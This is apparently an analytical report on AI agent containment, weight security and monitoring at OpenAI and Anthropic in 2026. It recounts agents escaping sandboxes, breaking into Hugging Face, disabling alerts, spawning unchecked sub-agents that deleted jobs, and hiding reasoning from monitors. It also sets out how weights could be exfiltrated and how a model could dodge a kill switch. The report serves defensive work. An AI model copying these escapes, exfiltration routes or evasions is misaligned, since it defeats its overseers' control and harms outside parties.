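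The harm was small mainly because the model posted only a training trick for a public contest. It could have posted unreleased research or a customer's data the same way, and closing the pull request would not have undone the leak. It also helped that OpenAI had given the model to a limited group and was monitoring its use, so the company could pause access before many people relied on the model.

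Limiting the model's credentials might have prevented the posting even after the sandbox failed. Opening a pull request requires a GitHub login as well as an internet connection, and OpenAI doesn't explain whose login the model used. Without a login that could write to public repositories, the model would probably have had to find or create an account before it could post.

Before restoring access, OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had seen and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It added a monitor that looks at the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked what is happening. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done. These measures are sensible, but they are mostly alignment and monitoring, and OpenAI's list does not include narrower permissions.

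To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. Permissions seem to have helped keep the severity low. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging in to its user's other machines without good reason. It also tried other employees' machines but could not get in. An account limited to one machine would have stopped it earlier. In another case, the model tried to shut down every process on its machine that it had permission to, and only a timeout prevented it.

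OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. That is encouraging, but the period was short and only a limited group was using the model.

### Anthropic's internal controls

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes several layers of safeguards around the models its own staff use. In one of them, Claude Opus 4.8 reviews proposed changes to the company's code. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, infers from this that people no longer do most of the reviewing. If he is right, the review may be less reliable than it appears, because Claude may miss flaws in code written by another Claude model with similar blind spots.

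The company also uses sandboxes and blocking classifiers. It admits that a sandbox might be misconfigured, and mostly assumes in its planning that a model could escape. Thezvi reports that the company also expects a model could get around the classifiers when it really mattered.

One accident in the report happened where several of these protections were missing. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of running jobs. Anthropic was not logging or monitoring this employee's use of AI, so it found out only because the jobs had disappeared.

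Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record that could confirm this. The company has since added blocking controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters.

Giving each agent a separate identity would have addressed the accident more directly. If an agent can delete only the jobs it started, this kind of mistake destroys only its own work. Similarly, when an agent starts others, the new agents should get only the permissions their share of the task requires, and they should not be able to drop a check that applied to the agent that started them.

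### Limits in the products customers use

Users differ in how well they can supervise an agent. Anthropic designed Claude Code for developers, who can usually read a command and judge whether it is safe. Cowork's users often can't, so asking them to approve commands would offer little protection. Cowork therefore runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has selected and some settings. If the agent misbehaves, it can damage the contents of those folders but nothing else on the computer, at least until the user connects it to other services.

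This isolation created a problem for corporate customers because the detection software many companies run on employees' computers couldn't inspect activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export a record of events afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

A limit outside the model also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it. In September 2026, Nvidia, which makes the processors that most AI companies use, announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of tools for this purpose. One part, OpenShell, is open-source software that sets boundaries for an agent from outside both the model and the program that runs it. Another, Sentry, watches the agent from a separate processor that handles a server's data traffic. This is meant to keep Sentry out of the agent's control even if the agent takes over the main processor. Nvidia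 claims that Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds of it trying to cross its boundary. This is the company's own account, published by IT-Online, and Nvidia sells the hardware that Sentry runs on.

In the Hugging Face break-in, the agents got out through a package server that OpenAI's network rules allowed them to contact. The break-in therefore only partly fits the pattern Nvidia sees across the recent incidents, in which agents got around application-layer controls to finish their tasks. A watchdog that enforced the same rules in milliseconds would also have allowed the connection, unless its threat detection had flagged the traffic as unusual. Faster and more independent enforcement is valuable, but the rules it enforces also have to be right.

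The platform also lets staff extend an agent's permissions during a task. Salesforce and Nvidia built a connection that shows the agent's requests in Slack, where staff can approve or reject them. This could reduce the delay that makes narrow permissions frustrating, but it could also bring approval fatigue to Slack, where people already ignore many messages.

### Lost usefulness

Tight limits can make a product harder to use even when they work. Anthropic originally ran Cowork's whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. It then moved the agent's main loop out of the machine, leaving only the code the agent executes to run there, and says this had little effect on security. OpenAI deliberately made the first version of its new safeguards for the long-running model conservative, and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people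 less.

Limits that waste people's time can also weaken security, because people find ways around them. An engineer who has to request three tokens for one bug may go back to lending the agent her own login, which leaves the company worse off than if it had issued a slightly wider token. The company can watch for this by recording what agents ask for. A permission that staff grant every time probably belongs in the standard token for that kind of task, and one that no agent has used for a month can probably be removed.

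## Preventing the theft or escape of model weights

A company can cancel an agent's token within seconds, but if someone steals a copy of the model's weights, the company can't switch the copy off or see what the thief does with it.

A stolen copy also lacks most of the model's safeguards. The classifiers that block dangerous answers are separate programs on the company's servers, so a thief who takes only the weights does not get them. The model's training to refuse is part of the weights, but the thief can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance until it stops refusing. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that this is probably easy, and that a model may be unable to pass the company's misuse tests once its weights are public.

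A thief also has more time to misuse a model than a customer does. Anthropic expects a model to contribute to a biological or chemical weapon mostly through long projects with many conversations. A thief can work on such a project for months without having to get past the classifiers repeatedly or risk losing an account, as a customer would.

Weight security also has to prevent tampering. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) raises the possibility that very skilled attackers could modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or make the model serve their own goals. The company might not notice, because nothing would be missing. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights.

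### When the model is the thief

An agent normally cannot read its own weights, because they are held in the memory of the chips that run the model, while the agent's commands run in a sandbox on a different computer. To copy itself out, the model would have to break into the machines that store or serve the weights, send a very large file past the network perimeter, and find somewhere to run it. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each would need at least 25 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold its weights.

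In the incidents described so far, agents sent out requests, messages and small programs, not weights. But some of the steps toward stealing weights now look plausible. OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster in July 2026, and took over an application that a customer was running on a cloud company's machines.

Most controls against weight theft also work against a model trying to escape, but controls that rely on a model's judgment may not. In 2025 Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine code changes in repositories that contained model weights and security infrastructure, especially changes to less sensitive files. This saves a lot of work, but a misaligned model would be well placed to approve changes that weaken those protections.

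A model could also start an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's own machines. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because the weights would never leave the company's systems. The company would need to control who can start jobs on its chips and account for everything running there.

### Which control stops which attacker

| Control | Attacker it is mainly aimed at | What can get past it |
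|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and programs that can read the weights | An outsider who has taken over an ordinary employee's account | One of the accounts that still has access |
| Approval by two people | A single insider, or a thief with one stolen account | Two people working together, or an approver who doesn't read the request |
| Encryption in storage | Someone who takes a disk or copies a stored file | Anyone who also gets the key |
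| Encryption in use | A cloud provider's staff, or an intruder who controls the host computer | A flaw in the chip, or in the program trusted with the key |
| Separate, hardened cluster | An intruder arriving through the office network or outside software | A shared service or a maintenance connection |
| Limit on outgoing data | Anyone already inside, including a model | A smaller file, an exempt transfer or a disk in a bag |
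| Vetting and monitoring of staff | An employee whom someone has bribed, coerced or planted | A person with a clean record, or a model |

Reducing access is the cheapest of these controls, but researchers often have good reasons to handle weights directly. In February 2026 Anthropic considered testing a system in which everyone, including its own researchers and training programs, would use models only through an interface, without direct access to the weight files. Very few accounts would then give a thief access to the weights. But some research, such as studying a model's internal workings, needs more access than an interface usually provides.

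Under Anthropic's version of two-person approval, an employee who wants access to weights has to log in with a physical security key and give a reason, and a second person has to approve the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. This should work better than the approvals that wear out users of coding agents, since requests to read raw weights ought to be rare.

Encryption in storage is routine, but a chip normally has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted in memory and decrypting it only inside a protected area. The processor can also prove which program is running there before anyone sends it the key. In February, Anthropic listed a study of using confidential computing throughout model development among its candidate projects, but in April it chose two others. Confidential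 computing may therefore not cover a whole training run for some time.

Many thefts of model weights would begin on an employee's laptop. Anthropic lets its devices run only programs on an approved list, which stops most ordinary malware. It has also installed decoys, known as honeypots, that have no legitimate use, so any attempt to open one is a sign of an intruder or an AI agent exploring beyond its task.

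### How long the weights take to leave

A limit on outgoing data only delays a theft, so its value depends on how long the delay is.

A model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes (10¹² × 2 bytes). A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it can transfer the whole file in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days.

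Whether 23 days is long enough depends on how quickly the company detects a theft. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September breach within 15 minutes. In that time, a thief with the fast connection could have taken more than half of the file, and a thief with the slow one less than a gigabyte. In July, OpenAI's agents had been back on the internet for 11 days before the company detected suspicious activity. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could have taken about 0.95 terabytes in 11 days, just under half of the file.

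A thief has little use for half a file of weights, but can shrink the whole file before sending it out. Developers often store weights less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. At half a byte per parameter, the same model takes up 500 gigabytes and works somewhat less well. Copying it out at 1 megabyte a second takes under six days. To keep the delay at 11 days, the company would need a limit of about 0.5 megabytes a second (500 gigabytes ÷ 11 days). It should therefore base its limit on the smallest copy worth stealing, which may be smaller than the file it stores.

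Using several channels speeds up the theft further. If the limit applies to each machine separately and the thief controls ten, the smaller copy is out in about 14 hours, so the limit has to cover the total data leaving the environment. A thief can also bypass the network limit by carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold 2 terabytes.

Legitimate transfers are harder to deal with. A company has to send weights to the data centres that serve its customers, including data centres that belong to other firms, and 23 days is too long for each transfer. These transfers need an exemption from the limit, and a thief who can use the exemption could take the weights quickly. The company can reduce this risk by allowing only approved destinations and encrypting the file with a key that only the destination has. Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to have equivalent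 security controls.

The limit does not protect small secrets. A document explaining how to train the model might be a few megabytes and would take seconds to transfer out.

Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. It expected to lower them until even an attacker with deep access to its systems would find it very hard to take the weights unnoticed. Anthropic also found a more immediate benefit, because setting the limits required it to work out where its data was going.

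### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company had not yet determined whether the model needed this much protection and applied the standard as a precaution. The standard is an early example of a developer explaining in detail the purpose of its weight security and which attackers it was meant to stop.

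Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It considered six routes to theft: employees' devices, the software supply chain, physical break-ins, cloud services, the gradual widening of limited access, and the final transfer of data out of the company. It put more than 100 new controls in place. It had expected to need 5–10% of its employees in security, and 5.2% worked in security or related roles at the time.

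"Most attackers" included activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack widely without a specific target. The term excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups that have the resources of a state and can build new attacks from unknown flaws. Anthropic excluded them because it did not expect the model to meaningfully increase their ability to do harm, and it thought further testing would confirm this.

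Excluding state attackers from the standard was defensible when a model's main danger was helping people with a basic scientific education make weapons, since states already have trained scientists. The case for excluding them weakens as models improve at hacking and AI research, because states want those capabilities too. The exclusion therefore needs a new justification for each new kind of capability, even if the wording of the standard stays the same.

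The standard lists "internal employees" among the attackers it covers, but a footnote limits this to "basic" insider risk and excludes sophisticated insiders. Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by access rather than skill, as people who have standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access to them. The term would therefore include a careless engineer on the training team but not a highly skilled hacker in the sales department.

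So the standard promised protection only against the employees who would find it hardest to steal the weights. Anthropic added this limit in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it lists as taking effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the standard.

The change has a fair defence. Stopping a trusted engineer is one of the hardest problems in security, and it is better for a company to admit that it can't promise this than to promise it anyway. Anthropic also had controls aimed at such people, including two-person approval, and said it would strengthen its protection against them. But narrowing a requirement days before having to meet it invites the suspicion that the company fitted the requirement to its existing controls. Anthropic could have kept the wider requirement and reported that it didn't yet meet it.

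Neither list of attackers includes AI models. If Anthropic applied the insider definition to its own agents, an agent doing research on a cluster where weights are in use would count as a sophisticated insider, so the standard would not cover it.

### From a prototype to restricted clusters

Anthropic's plans for 2026 were more ambitious, because it thought the world's best-resourced attackers might one day target it. One project was a small prototype of working under extreme security, with isolated networks and only a few tightly limited remote connections. In May it postponed the first phase by four and a half months so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

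By October, Anthropic had run workloads in prototype environments to measure how much they would reduce productivity, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments soon. It had done little on the matching physical controls. Anthropic (2026) then added the physical security of data centres to its goals because the company was building more of its own. Anthropic publicly grades itself against these goals but says they are "not hard commitments".

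In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to go slowly enough to stay safe. Anthropic has begun to require highly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Restricted clusters are not necessarily isolated, so Anthropic may still have the doubts it expressed in May.

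Anthropic plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This addresses the theft of files too small for a limit on outgoing data to stop. It will also restrict many more researchers, so the loss of productivity that Anthropic measured in its prototypes will matter more.

Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers this typical of what AI-driven searches are uncovering across the industry. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, and it doesn't show how many are left.

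A company can estimate how many flaws its first search missed by running a second one. Suppose a different team searches a copy of the same systems from before the fixes and finds 1,000 flaws, 900 of which were already on the list. The first search then caught about 90% of the flaws, so the total was about 20,000 (18,000 ÷ 0.9), and it missed about 2,000. This works only if the two searches are independent. If the same model ran both, it would probably overlook many of the same flaws twice, and the estimate would be too low.

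Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own, which Claude helps to write. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) describes this as part of the effort to make the weights harder to steal. It should reduce supply-chain attacks, and attackers can't as easily study code they have never seen. But outsiders have tested widely used software for years, and in Cowork the component that failed was the one Anthropic had written itself. It is also uncomfortable to have a model write the software that guards its own weights, although careful review by people would help.

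### The delay to January 2027

To make time for this work and for better alignment, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

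It makes sense to improve weight security before pre-training starts. A training run saves copies of the unfinished weights, which could be stolen well before the model is complete, and moving a huge run to a safer cluster halfway through would be very disruptive. OpenAI experienced this kind of disruption in August, when it tightened security around work that was already under way.

Critics doubt how much the delay means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that both the original date and the new one come from Anthropic, which also decides when its security is good enough to begin pre-training. The post also notes that the delay was not new in late November, because Anthropic had already told investors in a stock market filing of 26 October that it had put off pre-training for more than a month to protect its weights from theft. The post accepts that the filing makes the delay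 more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The filing is weaker evidence of how much safer the weights will be in January.

### Models with public weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run them. After release, protections against theft no longer apply, and the developer can't withdraw a version that turns out to be dangerous.

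Frameworks for open-weight models therefore rely mainly on the decision to release. Meta and Zhipu, which have both published weights, promised in the Seoul commitments not to deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks tolerable. Under its 2025 framework, Meta would not release a model rated as high risk until mitigations had lowered the rating. Such promises offer little protection unless the developer tests the model after fine-tuning it to remove its refusals, as a hostile user would. The developer also needs to leave a margin for error, because users will keep improving the model for years. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data can help, because a user then has to teach the model something new instead of just removing a refusal.

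Security still matters before release. If a developer's tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, withholding it protects nobody once the weights have been stolen. After release, users need a way, such as a digital signature, to check that the file they downloaded is the one the developer published.

Public weights also have security advantages. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on machines with no internet connection, which it can't do with a model hosted on another company's servers. Public weights helped Hugging Face investigate the July break-in. The company first used a commercial model, but the provider's safeguards blocked this use, so it switched to Zhipu's open-weight GLM 5.2, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*.

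That month, more than two dozen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google, signed a letter by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, against broad early restrictions on open-weight models. The letter argued that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei didn't sign. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control, and he opposed a ban. But he rejected both of the letter's security claims, and wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

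Each side may be right about a different danger. In cybersecurity, a defender with a good model can find and fix a flaw within days, and in the Hugging Face case a closed model failed a defender. Amodei worries mainly about biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years to produce and distribute. An open-weight developer's framework therefore needs to be strictest about biology, where others would have the least chance of repairing the damage from a mistaken release.

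## Testing the limits and stopping a model that crosses them

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can stop it if the developer notices in time that the model has crossed a limit. Once the developer has published the model's weights, it can no longer do so. Developers can also look for weak points beforehand by telling their own models to try to break out.

### Why a configured limit needs testing

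A setting shows what an engineer intended, which may differ from what the system does. In September 2026, a model found a route to the internet from an OpenAI training environment that should have had none. Anyone who reviewed only the plans for that environment would have approved it.

Keeping software up to date helps but is not enough. OpenAI's tests found a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software relies on. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, before anyone knew the flaw was dangerous, but that its developers had not released a new version. A company that installed every update on the day it came out would still have had the flaw.

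Test results also go out of date as models improve, even if the environment stays the same. Suppose a sandbox has one flaw, which today's model finds once in 10,000 attempts. A test of 1,000 attempts then has about a 90% chance of finding nothing (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). If the next model finds the same flaw once in 100 attempts, a test of the same length has only about a one in 23,000 chance of missing it.

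In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI similarly concedes that alignment evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. OpenAI had already seen this with a model built for long tasks. When staff began using it, it failed in ways that existing evaluations had not covered.

### Ordering models to break out

OpenAI said in October that it continuously tests its containment by setting teams of its strongest models to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries, or communicate with agents they should be isolated from. A weaker model would be a poor tester, because its failure to escape would show little about a stronger one. Using teams also makes sense because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July shared what they found on a message board.

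Some of the agents reached the internet through unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and told the maintainers of the affected programs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training on 1 October.

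The September breach is a little alarming because OpenAI had spent the previous two months strengthening these environments. But it is also good evidence that the testing works. If the same testers later find nothing, that will be stronger evidence of security than the same result from testers who have never found a flaw. A company can check how well its testers perform by planting a few flaws and counting how many they find.

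The tests carry some risk. A successful attempt puts a capable agent on the live internet with instructions to get past security, which is close to how the July incident began. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines call for a safety analysis before anyone runs such a test with a checkpoint (a partly trained version of a model). At a minimum, someone should watch the test and have a reliable way to stop it.

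### What a clean result shows

OpenAI also reported that, in its tests, the agents had not discovered any way out of the sandbox that was both trivial to use and hidden from the company's monitors. This doesn't rule out a difficult route that agents could use secretly, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. The claim therefore covers the sandbox and the monitoring together, not the sandbox alone.

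Even if no agent escapes, the number of attempts limits what a company can conclude. A common rule of thumb is that after n failed attempts, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 3/n. (At that rate, all n attempts would fail about one time in twenty.) After 3,000 failed attempts, the escape rate could still be about one in 1,000. To show that it is below one in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 failed attempts.

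Agents in ordinary training are usually not trying to escape, so they should escape less often than agents in a test that are trying to. But the rule also assumes that attempts are independent, and 3,000 attempts by copies of one model may all miss the same flaw. A different model or a human expert might find it quickly.

The result also depends on how hard the model tried. A model that fails to escape may be unable to, or it may have given up early, lacked a tool it needed, or held back on purpose. Telling a model to break out tests the barrier. OpenAI instead gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra an ordinary task and some tempting infrastructure, which tests what a model is inclined to do, so Astra's perfect record there is not evidence that its sandbox would hold.

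Inclinations are hard to measure because a model may behave better or worse when it recognises a test. OpenAI studied models that often "metagame", or reason about how someone will monitor or reward a task. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Containment tests that depend on the model's full effort have the same weakness, so companies should be wary of a passing result if the model plainly recognised what was being tested.

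### What monitoring adds to access limits

Tests will miss some flaws, so a company needs to know when a limit has failed. Monitoring can detect these failures, but only in the activity it covers. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. That monitoring did not cover the cyber evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

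OpenAI's August rules required the company to monitor all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the rules required monitoring whenever the model used tools. By late October, OpenAI was also monitoring all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*.

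If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good default because the teams pause the activity when they are unsure. In June, by contrast, on-call staff who investigated a security alert about the same cyber evaluation advised that there was no need to stop it.

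False alarms make it hard to rely on paging people. If agents complete a million turns a day and the monitor wrongly flags one turn in 10,000, it will raise 100 false alarms a day, or about one every 14 minutes, and people will stop treating them as emergencies. OpenAI reduces the number by passing each flagged case through several automated reviewers before alerting a person. Even so, Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other alerts reach people only during working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal Codex use.

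The Codex exception is worrying because an agent in internal use may have real credentials and access to the company's code, so a person may most need to step in there. False alarms are probably also most common there, because employees ask for so many different things. But if a company relies on alerts and does not send them for internal use, it needs tighter permissions to compensate.

Monitoring systems also need protection from the agents they monitor. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include the monitoring system's notifications and disabled security alerts. It seems to have been trying to follow its instructions, so better alignment might not have helped much. A simpler fix would be to give agents accounts that cannot change alert settings.

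Monitoring takes a lot of compute. OpenAI estimated in August that it added roughly 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. This overhead varies a lot between workloads, and it gives companies an ongoing incentive to define "monitored" narrowly. A framework should therefore specify which activity is monitored, not just that a monitoring system exists.

### How long a breach can last

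Under the August rules, OpenAI also aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. The teams then had up to 30 minutes to review it, so up to an hour could pass before a pause.

The delay measured from the agent's action can be longer, because the monitor has to look at the activity first. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, for frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex use, OpenAI runs its checks when an agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to make room for more. An agent can do a great deal in one long turn. OpenAI is moving to checks no more than 30 minutes apart. An action just after one check could then go unexamined for half an hour, and adding the times in the August rules would bring the worst case to about 90 minutes.

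Access limits determine how much harm an agent can do before it is stopped. In an hour, an agent could copy all the weights of a trillion-parameter model over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, but a cap of 1 megabyte per second would let it copy only 3.6 gigabytes.

### The September breach and the 11-day halt

On 20 September, a research model in training used a mistake in the DNS configuration to reach an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person was reviewing it within about 18 minutes, far sooner than the August rules required.

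The monitor had worked and a person had responded almost at once, but stopping the run took much longer. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, which led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Someone shut it down by hand around two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the alert had the highest priority, the August rules would have called for a pause about 45 minutes after the breach (15 minutes for the alert and 30 for the review).

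| Step | August 2026 rules | Breach of 20 September | Position by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of the monitor picking up the activity | Within 15 minutes of the breach | Usually within 15 minutes at the highest priority |
| Review | Up to 30 minutes, then a pause unless the alert is clearly false | Began 3 minutes after the alert | A pause that starts by itself after 30 minutes was in development in late October |
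| Stop | The teams pause the activity | By hand, around 2.5 hours later | Within 35 seconds of a stop order |

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. IT之家 reports that the pause lasted 11 days. The pause was a broad response to a single run with limited internet access, but a configuration error can affect every run in the same environment, and OpenAI had just learned that it could not rely on a run to stop. The company used the time for the repairs and red-teaming described above.

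### Stopping a job from outside

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to Raj, each job gets an identification number when it starts, and sends that number to the inference engine (the software that runs the model) whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a stop order, the engine refuses the job's further requests.

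Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the job's own code. OpenAI chose this design because researchers constantly write and change that code, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. The inference engines are fewer and more uniform. OpenAI says that output stops at most 35 seconds after Control Room receives the order. There is a delay because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests, and the company is trying to eliminate this delay.

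If the reviewer in September could have used Control Room immediately, the run could have ended less than 19 minutes after the breach. But the 35 seconds Control Room takes to stop a job start only after someone decides to stop it, and in September people were unsure whether they should. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the monitor can now send the order itself. This removes the hesitation, but a false alarm could now interrupt a costly training run instead of just bothering an engineer.

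If Control Room goes down, whether because of a fault or an attack, the engines deny all requests until it returns, so an agent that crashed it would only lose its own access. When The Insider described the system, this already applied to research on frontier models, and OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

There are two obvious ways around such a system. One is to run a model on an engine that never requests permission, as a model might do if it started an unauthorised copy of itself. OpenAI says it continuously checks for models running outside Control Room. The other is through programs that are already running, since, as CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the underlying research process may continue after the model loses its authorisation. If an agent had started a script to copy files to an outside server, cutting off the model would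 presumably not end the transfer. Responders would also need to close the network connection and cancel any credentials the script was using.

CIOL also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the 35-second figure under different conditions, and no data on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were mistaken. The 35-second figure is plausible because the mechanism is simple. Data on how often OpenAI uses the mechanism, and how quickly after an alert, would be more informative.

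### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI ran its new monitoring system on the agents' recorded activity to see whether it would have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Business Today reports that the system would have alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems. If the responders had then followed the August rules, they would have paused the evaluation more than 29 hours before the breach.

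This shows that the activity was detectable, and that OpenAI's main failure was to leave the evaluation unmonitored. Missing the activity would have been a good reason to distrust the new system. But catching it is only weak evidence that the system will catch future incidents, because the people who improved the monitoring already knew what the July agents had done. They probably built a system that is good at recognising those particular actions, even if they didn't mean to.

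Future models may also be harder to monitor. OpenAI's monitors examine a model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and the company says that advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. A recording of July's agents cannot be used to measure how well the monitors would work against a model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning.

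A replay doesn't test how people respond either, because it ends with an alert. In both June and September, the problems came after the alert. Paging limits could also delay a response. If an evaluation like the one in July counts as work that pages staff only in office hours, an alert at six on a Friday evening might wait until nine on Monday morning. That is 63 hours, about twice the margin in the replay. An automatic pause would remove this delay.

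The September breach is better evidence, because the monitors caught a model that was not following a script. But it is one case, and a company can count only the breaches it discovers. Diario TI says OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but does not publish detection rates.

A stronger test would use incidents that the monitors' designers have never seen. OpenAI may have many such incidents. The Straits Times reports that the company has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. OpenAI could withhold some of these cases from the monitoring team and use them only for testing. It could also stage a harmless breach late on a Saturday night, without warning the responders, and measure the time until the job stops.

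### From test results to a safety case

Developers still have to turn these scattered results into a decision about whether a training run may start. OpenAI uses a safety case for this. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that safety-critical industries used such arguments long before AI companies did, to justify deploying a system in a given context. OpenAI applies them at an earlier stage, to training.

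OpenAI published its guidelines on 29 September, two days before it resumed training. According to the summary in OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, they cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents. They recommend containment tests, protected transcripts and an alert system that can page a person and pause a run automatically. The September run had no working automatic pause nine days earlier.

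Suppose a company wants to argue that agents in a planned run will not cause serious harm through the internet. It might break the argument into these claims.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in this run cannot reach the internet | Escape attempts by strong models, including attempts through the saved copy of the web | A more capable checkpoint, or a new service in the environment |
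| If an agent gets out, the monitors will notice | Staged breaches, unseen past incidents, the September detection | A model that hides its reasoning, or activity the monitors don't cover |
| After an alert, the run will stop in time | Drills timed from the breach to the halt | Nobody on duty, or doubt about who should decide |
| Investigators can trust the records | Transcripts in write-once storage | Actions that never reached the transcript |

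Setting out the argument this way shows which claim each piece of evidence supports. Control Room's 35 seconds supports only part of the claim about stopping in time, and a successful replay supports only part of the claim about noticing. The two claims also depend on each other. A fast shutdown doesn't help if the monitors miss the breach, and in September the monitors caught the breach but the shutdown was slow.

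The best model for testing the claim about containment is one from the training run itself, which doesn't exist until the run is under way. A company can start with its strongest existing model and leave a margin for improvement, then repeat the test with each important checkpoint. It has to keep the safety case open to revision during the run and decide in advance which results would stop the run. For example, it might pause the run after any escape to the live internet until engineers have closed the route and a model has failed to reopen it in a new test.

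OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unanticipated complexity. A model changes throughout training, and its developers discover some of its abilities only afterwards, whereas an aircraft changes between its certification and its first flight only in ways that engineers make and record.

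Six weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI said that every research workload involving an agent had to have an approved one. Both statements can be true only if the approved cases still fall well short of the standard in industries such as nuclear power. Even a rough safety case is useful, because researchers writing one must state which services an agent can reach and who will stop it. But the name could make a short internal form sound as rigorous as the safety case required to license a nuclear reactor.

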